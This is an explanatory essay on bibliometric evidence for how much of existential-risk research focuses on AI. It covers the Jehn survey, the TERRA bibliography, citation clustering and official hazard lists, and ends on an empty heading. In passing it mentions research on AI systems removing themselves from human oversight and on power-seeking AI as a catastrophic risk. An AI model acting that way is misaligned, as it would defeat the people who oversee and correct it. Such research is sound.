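# How much of existential-risk scholarship is about AI: the evidence from publications and citations

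## What is being counted, and why does it matter?

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The field is small and has used its present name for about 25 years. Its members and critics disagree about how much it focuses on AI, and why. Researchers can check some of their claims with bibliometrics, the study of a research field by counting its publications, references, authors and affiliations.

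Critics trace AI's prominence to a few founders and funders. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", the belief that a technologically advanced future could hold enormous value and that humanity has an overwhelming duty to protect it. They say that most of the field is based in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that billionaires and millionaires give it disproportionate support and often advise it. They also object to how researchers choose hazards. Researchers who ask whether a hazard could kill everyone must explain fully how it would do so. Cremer and Kemp argue that this is easier for a technology nobody has built than for climate change, where far more data constrain the explanation, and that AI therefore ranks above hazards with better evidence. The dispute has since reached national politics.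 Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the attack called it a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk.

Defenders answer that AI gets attention because the danger is large. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord judged AI the biggest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years. Cremer and Kemp reply that his estimate relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, which they think is a poor guide to the question. Major donors have reasoned similarly to Ord. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that the effective-altruist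 funders GiveWell and Open Philanthropy described AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, as an extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable cause.

Publication counts can test some of the factual claims in this argument, but they can't settle which side is right about the danger. A field might devote half its papers to AI because AI is the largest hazard or because donors pay for AI papers, and the count would be the same. If AI dominates the field, most papers should be about AI, or at least far more than are about any other hazard. If money drove the change, AI's share should have grown after the large donors took up the cause in the mid-2010s, and the papers should come mainly from institutions those donors support. If researchers were responding to the hazard itself, scholars with no tie to the movement should have taken up the subject too,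 especially as AI systems improved. These tests are loose, because a donor who correctly spots a neglected danger produces much the same pattern of publications as one who follows a fashion.

A count of papers about AI also combines warnings and rebuttals, though the rebuttals are few. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) noted that the media and opinion pages extensively cover criticism of the focus on AI catastrophe, but hardly any scholarly publications develop it systematically. For instance, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru questioned at a public meeting in June 2023 how much attention such worries deserve. Databases of papers do not include remarks like hers, so the scholarly record understates how much people dispute the subject.

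### The two kinds of risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". His paper *Existential Risks* (2002; first version 2001) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm; genocide is local and terminal; the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. A world war with conventional weapons is not an existential risk under this definition, because humanity could eventually recover. Put simply, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably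 severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The same paper has some bearing on the charge that the founders made AI the field's main subject. Bostrom listed the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly in order of how probable he thought them. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion, but AI was one worry among several in 2002.

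The term "global catastrophic risk" came into general use with *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), a book of essays by 25 experts that covers natural disasters, nuclear war, terrorism, global warming, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology, AI and social collapse. The book loosely defines such a risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. On a web page of the same name that year, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths would not qualify and one with 10 million would, but it saw no need to set an exact threshold. Later authors have used a much higher threshold. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite a loss of at least 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people.

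A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious harm to a large part of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Sundaram and Mani treat existential risks as the extreme subset of these risks. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

These definitions affect any count of AI papers, because different authors use the two terms. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, the main survey of the field, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) observed that most of the AI documents they examined use "existential risk". A search for that phrase alone would probably return a larger share of AI papers than a search for only "global catastrophic risk".

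### The movement and the institutes

Effective altruism is a little over 15 years old. Its adherents compare causes by asking how large a problem is, whether money or work can help, and how few others are working on it. Early on, this led them to malaria nets and deworming pills. Many of the movement's organisations later moved from global poverty towards AI. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a critical account, dates this shift to 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours named AI the world's most pressing problem.

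Taillandier and colleagues describe how Open Philanthropy changed its view of AI risk. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later led the foundation, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI-risk organisation. He changed his mind in 2015, partly because of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He had concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the matter than Bostrom or the institute's staff. Critics can see this as a donor taking direction from a very small circle, while defenders can see it as a donor finding a neglected problem, which is what donors following the movement's method are supposed to look for. People within the movement also disagreed, and the philosopher Peter Singer, one of its best-known advocates, expressed reservations about putting existential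 risk ahead of poverty.

Four research bodies come up repeatedly in the counts:

- The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led at the University of Oxford, opened in 2005 and closed in 2024.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, dates from 2011 and studies a wide range of hazards.
- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank also from 2011, is the home of Seth Baum, one of the field's most prolific authors.
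- The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), based in Colorado, works on how to keep people fed after a catastrophe that cripples farming.

People at these same places did much of the counting. Florian Jehn, the lead author of the main survey, works at ALLFED, and several of his co-authors are at the Cambridge centre, including Luke Kemp, who criticised the field in *Democratising Risk*. The survey therefore comes from inside the field, though its authors do not all share one view of it.

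### How a bibliometric study works

The number of publications a researcher finds depends heavily on the database. Scopus and Web of Science are commercial catalogues of scholarly publications, and OpenAlex is a free one of similar scope. When Sundaram and Mani searched for "existential risk" in publications up to 2024, they found 455 documents in Scopus and 244 in Web of Science. For "global catastrophic risk", they found 131 and 76.

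The next step is the search, usually for exact phrases in titles and abstracts and sometimes in the full text. It finds researchers who use the field's vocabulary but misses others who do relevant work, such as a climate scientist who models the effects of nuclear war on harvests and never writes "global catastrophic risk", or an engineer who works on making AI systems safe and never writes "existential risk". Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that much more research is relevant to these risks than mentions them by name.

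The search also returns irrelevant papers, because authors use "existential risk" to describe threats to an industry or a patient's illness. Widening the search to any threat to humanity as a whole doesn't help much because, as Sundaram and Mani point out, it brings in a vast theological literature about the apocalypse. Somebody therefore has to read titles and abstracts to remove the irrelevant papers, and the result depends partly on who does the reading.

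Other work never enters the databases. Sundaram and Mani mention reports, informally circulated Google documents and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, though they call their evidence for this anecdotal. The problem probably affects AI research more than research on, say, volcanoes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists web forums and prize competitions alongside research papers among the ways AI safety's ideas developed and spread, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. A count of indexed publications therefore probably understates how much people have written about AI risk, though reasonable people will disagree about whether a forum post should count as scholarship.

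After removing the false hits, the researcher sorts the remaining documents by subject, either by hand or with an algorithm. The researcher can then calculate AI's share by dividing the number of AI-focused documents by the total number of documents in a stated body of existential-risk or catastrophic-risk literature.

### Counts and shares

The number of AI papers can rise sharply while AI's share of all papers stays the same. Jehn and colleagues found that the field's output rose from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. If, hypothetically, AI had accounted for a quarter of the total in both years, the number of AI documents would have grown fifteenfold, from about 2.5 to 37.5. A reader who plotted only the AI papers would see a steep rise in interest in AI, but not that the rest of the field had grown at the same rate.

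The number of documents about AI and their share of the total can move in opposite directions. If 5 of 10 documents were about AI at the start and 45 of 150 at the end, the number would have grown ninefold while the share fell from 50% to 30%. The claim that AI has crowded out other hazards is about shares, so a rising count does not support it.

Shares are also volatile when totals are small. In a year with 10 documents, replacing one paper on another hazard with one on AI raises AI's share by ten percentage points, compared with less than one point in a year with 150. Swings in the field's early years therefore mean very little.

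### Sorting papers by their references

To sort papers without reading every one, researchers often use bibliographic coupling, which measures how alike two documents are by the references they share. *Visualizing bibliometric networks* (van Eck and Waltman, 2014) traces the idea to Kessler's work in 1963 and explains that it is the reverse of co-citation, which links two papers when a third cites both. Coupling is more practical in a young field because researchers can place a paper as soon as it is published, using its reference list, whereas co-citation can't be used until later papers cite it.

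In the simplest version, the strength of the link between two papers is the number of references they have in common. Jehn and colleagues used a weighted version, called fractional counting. Each shared reference adds 1/*n* to the link, where *n* is the number of times documents in the dataset cite that reference. Take two papers with two references in common. A hundred documents in the dataset cite one of these references, and only four cite the other. Simple counting gives a link of 2. Fractional counting gives

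1/100 + 1/4 = 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26,

and nearly all of that comes from the rarer reference.

Links are weighted because citing a famous work reveals little about a paper's subject. Papers on asteroids, pandemics and AI may all cite Bostrom's 2002 paper for its definition, whereas two papers that cite the same obscure article on the design of AI systems probably do share a subject. Without the weighting, famous works would also dominate the network because they create so many links. A reference cited by 100 papers connects 4,950 pairs, and one cited by four papers connects six. Simple counting gives each pair a weight of 1, while fractional counting reduces the total weights to 49.5 and 1.5.

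Leydesdorff and Park noted in *Full and Fractional Counting in Bibliometric Networks* (2016) that the value of the weighting depends on the research question. It makes sense to count a few founding texts in full when measuring how heavily the field relies on them, but to give them less weight when separating AI papers from climate papers.

An algorithm then divides the network into clusters, groups of documents whose reference lists overlap more with each other than with the rest. The algorithm does not identify subjects, so researchers read through each cluster and name it. Each document goes into only one cluster, based on its references. A paper on AI regulation that mostly cites work on international governance may well be grouped with the governance papers, and a count of the AI cluster will then leave it out of AI's share.

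## How large is AI's share in the main survey of the field?

AI is the main subject of about a quarter of the documents published each year on existential and global catastrophic risk, according to Jehn and colleagues, who carried out the first systematic bibliometric review of the field. It is the largest subject in their data, with climate change a close second. They kept about a third of the documents they found, and the figure depends on which ones they kept.

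### From 3,437 documents to 1,105

The survey draws on a search of OpenAlex on 3 July 2024 for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in its title, abstract or, where OpenAlex had it, full text. The search returned 3,437 results. Because it took place halfway through 2024, the last complete year in the data is 2023.

A full-text search picks up papers that mention existential risk once in a closing paragraph. It also treats papers unevenly, because OpenAlex has the full text of some and only the title and abstract of others. The authors think they missed several papers on who might deliberately cause a global catastrophe, because those papers discuss the risks at length but don't use either phrase in the title or abstract.

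The authors then loaded the results into VOSviewer, a mapping program that van Eck and Waltman developed. It linked documents by their shared references, using the fractional weighting explained earlier. For each document, the authors added up the strength of all its links to get a "total link strength". Each reference that a document shares with others adds at most one to this total, so the total can never exceed the length of the document's reference list. They used these links to discard:

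- documents that shared no references with the main group
- documents with a total link strength below two, which they describe as sharing only a single reference with all the others
- clusters of five or fewer documents.

The unconnected documents were by far the largest loss. They made up roughly half the results, or about 1,700 documents.

VOSviewer sorted the rest into clusters. All nine authors went through the titles and abstracts and independently wrote a short description of every cluster, then agreed on names as a group. They dropped eight clusters that most of them thought had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, for instance because the papers were about patients' illnesses. Each author then took one to three of the remaining clusters and read the main documents, such as the most cited or most strongly linked. At this stage they dropped three more small clusters that contained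 very few relevant documents.

The final ten clusters contained 1,105 documents, or 32% of the original results. About 1,700 documents were unconnected, so roughly 600 more must have dropped out at the other steps.

Some irrelevant documents remained because the authors voted on whole clusters rather than individual papers. They acknowledge that their yearly totals still include false hits and papers that mention these risks only in passing. The field's overall growth looks similar in an older bibliography that researchers tagged by hand, so false hits probably don't explain the growth, but that comparison doesn't test AI's share.

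### The ten clusters

| Cluster | Main subjects | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, methods of estimating risk, duties to future generations, space settlement | Many early authors had a particular interest in AI and discuss it in general works |
| Artificial intelligence | Risks from AI, and replies to those who warn of them | Main subject |
| Climate change | Catastrophic warming, security, risks of geoengineering | No separate AI theme |
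| Governance | Global institutions, innovation, geoengineering | A proposed peace treaty to reduce the risk of states using superintelligent AI in war |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, earlier pandemics, public perception of risk | Bias and ethics of AI tools in public health |
| Transhumanism | Enhancing human bodies, minds and morals | A proposal for AI systems that could promote moral value after human extinction |
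| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after volcanic eruptions, nuclear war or the loss of electricity | Ord's *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the largest risk |
| Risk management and mitigation | Crisis planning, supply chains, interacting hazards | AI as a technological risk |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in how people judge risk | Most papers on a specific hazard concern AI or other technologies |
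| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology, possible futures of the life sciences | AI combined with biology or medicine |

Only some of these clusters deal with a particular hazard. Foundations, Governance, Transhumanism, Risk management and Reasoning each group papers by type of question, and a paper in any of them may cover several hazards or none. If these five clusters held 40% of the documents, AI's 25% of the whole field would be about 42% of the papers in the hazard clusters (25 divided by 60). Someone who wants to know how researchers divide their attention among hazards might reasonably prefer the second figure, but climate change's share would rise in the same proportion.

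Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. The survey describes this as striking given the long history of the threat, and suggests that nuclear researchers may see little need for the term "existential risk" because their field existed long before anyone used it. A few papers on nuclear war do appear in the wider dataset, including one arguing that 100 warheads are enough for any country to deter an attack. The survey also found surprisingly little on ecosystem collapse.

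### A quarter of the field

Jehn and colleagues report that "usually around a quarter" of each year's publications in the field focus on AI. At that share, AI would account for about 275 of the 1,105 documents in the whole dataset, and about 40 of the slightly more than 150 published in 2023. They write of the "dominance" of AI in the field, which is a strong word for this result. They put climate change close behind by number of papers, but give no exact count for either subject in the text of the article.

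On these figures, critics are right that AI gets more attention than any other hazard, but it is only slightly ahead of the next one. About three-quarters of the field's papers have some other main subject, so the stronger claim that the field is mostly about AI is wrong for this body of literature. In a 2020 study cited in the survey, Boyd and Wilson searched the United Nations' digital library for mentions of existential hazards and found that 69% concerned nuclear war, a far larger share than any hazard has in the research literature.

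Jehn and colleagues changed their explanation for AI's lead during peer review. In their draft, they attributed it to the origin of the field, which they said had "started out with a focus on risks from advanced AI". One of the two anonymous referees called this potentially misleading, pointing out that Bostrom's 2002 paper has one paragraph on AI risk and that the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* has one chapter on it, with much more on natural and nuclear risks. The referee thought the focus on AI came later, once researchers had studied the subject more.

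The revised survey traces the field's thinking to fears of nuclear war and acknowledges that Bostrom's paper mentioned AI only in passing, but it maintains that much of the early work under the name "existential risk" paid major attention to AI. This disagreement matters for the charge that a few founders set the agenda. If the referee is right, researchers turned to AI because of what they learned about it, while the survey's account leaves more room for the interests of a small early group. Counting clusters can't settle this, because either history could produce a large AI cluster. The revision also adds that the attention to AI "has intensified over time", which is hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that the clusters' proportions have stayed fairly similar since 2010.

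### What the AI cluster holds

Many papers in the AI cluster cover topics most people would expect. Turchin and Denkenberger (2020) classify catastrophic risks by the stage AI has reached: narrow systems that can't improve themselves, young systems that can, and mature systems that have done so for a long time and far exceed human abilities. McLean and colleagues (2023) review the literature and identify risks such as an AI system removing itself from human oversight. Others examine a single danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model a race in which competing teams must trade safety for speed, Maas and colleagues (2022) examine military uses of AI, and Sotala and Gloor (2017) consider futures in which most people survive but suffer greatly.

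The cluster also includes papers by Müller and Cannon (2022), Ćirković (2015) and Asp (2019), who criticise the arguments that AI is an existential risk and want researchers to concentrate on other dangers, such as biotechnology or nuclear weapons. Their papers count towards AI's share just as much as the papers they criticise. Some of the optimistic papers have little to do with catastrophe. One, by Yang and colleagues (2024), is a survey of how to use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in practice.

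Another substantial group of papers covers possible near-term harms from AI. Page and colleagues (2018) discuss malfunctions, malicious attacks and mismatched objectives in systems built for specific tasks. Bullock (2019) examines problems with AI in government and bureaucratic decisions, and Segessenmann and colleagues (2023) propose research on how AI shapes culture. These harms aren't always clearly separate from existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that current AI systems could make other catastrophes, including nuclear war, more likely by weakening cybersecurity and increasing political tension, although the systems are not an existential risk in themselves.

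Other papers discuss the moral and legal status of AI systems. Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed the literature and concluded that most scholars think artificial entities could in principle deserve moral consideration. Bryson and colleagues (2017) and Chesterman (2020) oppose giving AI systems legal personhood because they could not be held accountable as humans can. Accepting the claims in these papers does not require a view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

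A paper "about AI" in this survey therefore need not argue that AI threatens extinction. The survey doesn't count the papers of each kind, but it reports that most of the cluster is about existential risk. If the cluster is a quarter of the field, papers on AI as an existential risk, including sceptical ones, make up between an eighth and a quarter of the field, leaving aside any in other clusters.

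### AI and climate papers in other clusters

A quarter is a low estimate of the share of papers that discuss AI, because the algorithm puts each document in only one cluster. It put *The Precipice* in the cluster on food security, even though Ord ranks AI as the greatest risk. The survey suggests that this is because the book and the food papers both draw on many disciplines. The algorithm also put a paper by Boyd and Wilson (2020) on catastrophic risk from AI, and what New Zealand's policymakers could do about it, in the cluster on reasoning and risk. Most people sorting papers by hand would file that paper under AI.

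The survey reports that essentially all the other clusters discuss AI at least in part, but doesn't give the number of papers that do. In the pandemics cluster, for example, only a small fraction of the documents concern AI, and some of those are about the ethics of using AI tools during COVID-19. The share of papers that mention AI somewhere must be above a quarter, but the survey doesn't show how far above.

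Climate change is spread across clusters too. The most common theme in the governance cluster is geoengineering, especially proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. Most readers would consider this a climate subject. The foundations cluster includes papers on how climate change contributes to catastrophic risk and on what would happen if a collapsing society had to abandon geoengineering. The risk management cluster includes papers on climate change and government debt, and on how climate change affects geopolitics. Other climate papers fall outside the ten clusters.

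Since AI's lead over climate change is small, a count by subject could plausibly put climate change first. It could also widen AI's lead, if the other clusters contain more papers mainly about AI than about climate. Someone would have to read the documents to find out. Until then, it is less certain that AI ranks above climate change than that both are well ahead of the other hazards.

### The authors' judgement

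The other referee of Jehn and colleagues' paper noted that the analysis relied on a good deal of "subjective" evaluation and that anyone repeating it would be unlikely to get exactly the same results. The referee still considered the methods solid and as explicit as they could be.

The vote on which clusters to keep had little effect on which papers counted as AI papers, because the algorithm had already grouped them. It had more effect on the total used to calculate AI's share. For example, if the excluded clusters held 200 documents, none of them on AI, restoring them would lower AI's share from 25% to about 21%. Few people would want to restore the papers on individual patients, but some of the clusters excluded by majority vote may have been borderline.

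A stricter filter would probably raise AI's share. According to the survey, most papers in the pandemics cluster use "existential risk" as a general description of danger, and the transhumanism cluster contains some false hits. Several of the biotechnology papers don't focus on catastrophic risk, and only two papers in the climate cluster address what an existential risk from climate change would be. The AI cluster also has irrelevant papers, but most of it concerns existential risk. If a stricter filter removed a fifth of the AI papers and two-fifths of everything else, AI's share would rise to about 31%. These proportions are invented, but they show that careful researchers could get anything from about a fifth to nearly a third from the same search results.

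The size of the AI cluster also depends on the clustering algorithm's settings, which the survey left at their defaults. A finer division might have put the papers on the moral status of AI systems in their own cluster, which would have made the AI cluster smaller even with the same set of documents.

### The unconnected half

The roughly 1,700 unconnected documents are a more serious gap. Most share few references with the rest of the literature, which suggests that many have little to do with the field. Others had missing or incorrect reference lists in OpenAlex, so the algorithm could not place them, however relevant they were. The survey discusses the unconnected documents judged important in a manual review, but does not add them to the clusters.

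This group includes some well-known work on AI. In a 2022 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, Joseph Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe at 5%. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence for that kind of risk in 2023 and found no actual examples, but still saw reason for concern. Ben Goertzel argued in a 2015 article that Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had confused what is possible with what is likely. Cremer and Kemp's critique of the field, one of the best-known complaints about the attention paid to AI, was also unconnected, so it is missing from the 1,105 documents used to measure that attention.

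Including the missing documents could raise or lower AI's share. According to the survey, most of the unconnected papers belong with the foundations cluster, and many of these are books. Including them would enlarge the total and tend to lower AI's share. But AI researchers often publish preprints (papers posted online before peer review). If OpenAlex records the references of preprints less reliably than those of journal articles, the survey would miss a disproportionate number of AI papers.

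The survey's discussion lists 24 unconnected documents, of which six are on AI, 13 on foundations, four on pandemics and one on food. AI's share is a quarter, the same as among the clustered documents. This is mildly reassuring, but the 24 were chosen because they seemed important, so they are not a random sample of the 1,700. Sorting a random sample of a few hundred by hand would be a much better check.

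### Funding and affiliations

Jehn, who works at ALLFED, obtained funding for the study from Open Philanthropy. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, the two most prolific authors in the dataset, commented on earlier drafts. The authors declared no competing interests.

The funder and the lead author might prefer different conclusions. Open Philanthropy has spent heavily on AI safety and might want AI's prominence treated as reasonable. Jehn, who studies how to feed people after a volcanic eruption, could benefit if donors thought the field paid too much attention to AI. The authors recommend more research on subjects other than AI, though they say they aren't arguing for less research on AI. They also present the food-security cluster, Jehn's own area, as an example of how to combine insights from different disciplines.

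Neither interest could easily have changed the count, because Jehn and colleagues took the documents from OpenAlex, sorted them with an algorithm, and published their code and data for others to check. Their interests could more easily have affected how they described the result, such as by calling a quarter of the papers "dominance".

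## How far does the answer depend on which literature is counted?

AI accounts for about a quarter of the documents that use the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". If the literature is defined differently, AI's share can be below a tenth or above three-quarters, and neither result would contradict the survey by Jehn and colleagues.

Even the size of the field depends on which literature is counted. Bostrom suggested in 2013 that scholars had published less on "human extinction" than on "dung beetles". Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues replied in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020) that the literature on existential risks is voluminous and growing exponentially. They had searched for 29 phrases, while Bostrom's comparison concerned only one.

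Even within a single database, the number of documents found depends on the search terms. Sundaram and Mani's two Scopus searches found at most 586 documents in total. Shackelford and colleagues, using a longer list of terms, had already found 12,635 in Scopus by August 2018. Most of the extra documents were irrelevant, but well over a thousand were not.

### The Cambridge bibliography

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) is a bibliography run by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. To build it, Shackelford and colleagues started from the Global Challenges Bibliography, a hand-compiled list of publications up to 2013. In 2017 they searched Scopus with the keywords used to compile that list and checked which of the listed publications the search had missed. If a missed publication was in Scopus, they added keywords that would find it, unless the only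 ones that would were too general.

The final terms include "human extinction", "global catastrophe", "doomsday", "end of the world" and "survival of humanity". The search also checks each document's reference list for eight phrases, so a paper on nuclear war that never mentions existential risk can appear in the results if it cites Bostrom's 2002 paper, whose title contains the term.

Volunteers then read the titles and abstracts. Anyone could take part, and CSER invited those who judged at least 500 documents to become co-authors. By 31 August 2018, 51 people had judged 10,001 documents, of which 2,313 (23%) were judged relevant by at least one person. Nineteen of the 51 had judged 500 or more, including eight from CSER. The website showed documents in random order, so the 10,001 should be fairly representative of everything the search found.

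Under CSER's published rules for these judgements, a document must explicitly address the possibility, probability, impact or management of a catastrophe that kills about 10 million people or more, ends civilisation or causes human extinction. It need not use either standard phrase. A paper on the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone qualifies, but one on the geological traces of a past impact does not. Papers on climate change qualify only if they are about globally catastrophic climate change.

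The volunteers also tagged each relevant document by hazard, using ten categories:

- artificial intelligence
- biotechnology
- other science or technology, such as physics accidents and nanotechnology
- failure of technological systems, such as the electricity grid
- climate change
- ecosystem failure
- war or terrorism
- natural pandemics and other biological disasters
- cosmic disasters, such as asteroid impacts
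- geological disasters, such as supervolcanoes.

A document can have several tags, but the clustering algorithm that Jehn and colleagues used puts each document in only one group. Suppose that, of ten papers, three are only about AI, five are about other hazards and two compare AI with asteroids. Tagging would count five as AI papers. Clustering would count between three and five, depending on what the two comparative papers cite.

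AI has its own category, but nuclear weapons share one with biological and chemical weapons, terrorism and other conflict. To count the papers on nuclear war separately, someone would have to reread the papers.

TERRA does not provide a percentage to compare with the quarter. Shackelford and colleagues chart the number of documents per hazard but do not give the figures in their text, and the online list, CSER's *All publications*, shows no tags.

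A later report on the same data, Haselwimmer's *Concept Mapping for CSER’s “TERRA” Project* (2020), gives some idea of what the wider search adds. Haselwimmer mapped the documents by the words in their abstracts. Among documents that more than one person had judged relevant, he saw fairly distinct groups on climate change, AI, insurance, solar flares and asteroid impacts, overexploitation and extinction, and World War III. Jehn and colleagues, by contrast, found no cluster for nuclear war.

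The two studies differ in both how they searched for documents and how they grouped them, so the map doesn't show whether the search or the grouping made war more visible. Haselwimmer also warned that the mapping method can place unrelated documents close together. For instance, most of the articles around the "pandemic" label on one of his maps were about disasters in cities. His maps are some evidence that a wider search finds a distinct literature on war, but they are a poor guide to its size.

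### How far the judges agreed

Shackelford and colleagues measured agreement on the 5,961 documents that at least two people had judged for relevance. Overall agreement was 87%, mostly because so many documents were easy to reject. For 4,239 of them, nobody judged the document relevant. Agreement on the other 1,722 was 56%, with judgments split about evenly between relevant and irrelevant.

Only 628 documents had at least two votes in favour. Requiring one vote instead of two therefore makes the field almost three times as large, with the same search and readers.

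The choice would probably affect AI's share too. The judges agreed significantly more than average about papers on AI, biotechnology, climate change, biological disasters and cosmic disasters, with the highest agreement, 74%, on biotechnology. Agreement was close to average for war or terrorism, ecosystem failure, geological disasters and system failure. A two-vote rule would therefore tend to remove a larger share of the papers on war than of those on AI. As a hypothetical example, if 200 papers on each subject had one vote, and a second reader confirmed 70% of the AI papers and 50% of the war papers, 140 AI papers and 100 war papers would remain.

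Shackelford and colleagues offer three explanations for this pattern. Some hazards may be more central to how people define the field, in which case they think researchers should beware of marginalising the others. The hazards that people agree on may be bigger risks. Because the participants volunteered, they may have been unrepresentative. The first explanation would give some support to critics who think the field's early interests still shape what counts as relevant, but the data are consistent with all three.

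The volunteers were often generous in judging papers relevant. Their instructions asked them to be overly inclusive when unsure, and CSER's *Key concepts* acknowledges that some were too permissive, especially at first. The centre has removed some of the resulting false positives by hand. Haselwimmer found that one search phrase, "survival of human", had brought in medical papers on topics such as the survival of human cancer cells. He identified a block of 1,050 articles, largely on cell biology and medicine. No article in the block had been judged relevant by two people, though single volunteers had marked a few articles in that area as relevant.

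The public list still includes a 2007 analysis of the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act and a 2022 paper on managing agricultural risk, neither of which seems to belong under CSER's rules. Because of papers like these, AI's share would probably be too low if calculated from the uncleaned list. The list also includes papers that a narrower search could easily miss, such as one on how nuclear war would change the oceans and one on converting paper mills to make sugar during a global food catastrophe.

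TERRA is not fully independent of the survey by Jehn and colleagues. Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram co-wrote both papers, and David Denkenberger, a prolific author in the survey's data, was one of TERRA's main judges. TERRA's grant came from a different funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

### Whether the monthly updates are usable

Shackelford and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict which new documents are relevant. It uses the first 200 words of each abstract. They trained it on 80% of the judged documents that had abstracts and tested it on the remaining 20%.

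Two measures describe how well such a program works. Recall is the percentage of relevant documents that it finds, and precision is the percentage of the documents it selects that are relevant. A lower threshold for selecting documents raises recall but reduces precision:

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Documents selected from 2,758 unread | Estimated number relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
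| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

At the first setting, people need to read fewer than half of the new documents and miss very few relevant ones, but three-quarters of what they read is irrelevant. At the last setting, they miss half of the relevant literature. Shackelford and colleagues thought the program worked well for recommending papers and might replace human screening in reviews that don't have to be exhaustive.

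The classifier is much less useful for measuring AI's share, because it predicts whether a document is relevant but people still have to assign the hazard. It may also find papers on some hazards more easily than others. If volunteers labelled AI papers more consistently than papers on ecosystem failure, the classifier had clearer examples of AI papers to learn from. Shackelford and colleagues don't report its accuracy by hazard, so the size of any bias is unknown.

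CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* has monthly updates from June 2019 onwards, but they are too short to show much about how the field is divided. *TERRA updates 2019-2021* lists 69 publications for the 11 months from March 2020 to January 2021, between 2 and 13 a month. CSER's *Recent publications July 2020* (2020) also describes its contents as a selection of the papers identified that month, so a count would partly reflect the compiler's choices.

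The full bibliography is more promising because anyone can download it and retag the documents, though this would take a lot of reading. CSER says large language models may improve on its classifier, but it has so far been reluctant to use them for this.

### Hazards in official documents

AI looks less prominent in what governments have written. Boyd and Wilson's *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020) found only 97 mentions of existential risks in the United Nations' digital library, of which 67 (69%) were about nuclear war. The other 30 covered every other hazard as well as existential risks in general, so AI accounted for at most 31% of mentions, and presumably much less.

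This figure isn't directly comparable with the survey, because Boyd and Wilson counted mentions, whereas Jehn and colleagues counted documents by main subject. The UN has also dealt with nuclear weapons since its first year, and its documents reflect what member states negotiate about. The figure also predates the rapid growth in political interest in AI after 2022. But it does show that, as late as 2020, existential-risk researchers and diplomats had very different priorities. Critics and defenders of the researchers might disagree about whether they were out of step or had noticed something governments had missed.

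Official lists of hazards vary in how they treat AI. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Sundaram and Mani quote, names severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. It does not name AI, which falls under threats from "emerging technologies". Sundaram and Mani say the criteria for choosing these hazards are unclear.

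A year later, the International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a joint project with the UN's disaster-risk office, started from 302 hazards and identified 10 that could escalate into global catastrophes. It then added climate change and AI as the two "most transformative processes", because they could create or worsen other hazards. The project drew on a literature review, an expert survey and consultations. Sundaram and Mani, who work at CSER, helped write the briefing note, so AI's position in it partly reflects the field's own view.

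These lists don't measure how much attention a hazard gets, because each hazard takes up one line however many people study it. Lists also encourage the habit of treating hazards separately, which Sepasspour criticised in 2023, as Jehn and colleagues note. If researchers follow Sepasspour's advice and study several hazards together, papers will be harder to assign to a single main subject, and AI's share will depend more on how mixed papers are counted.

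### Research that never uses the term

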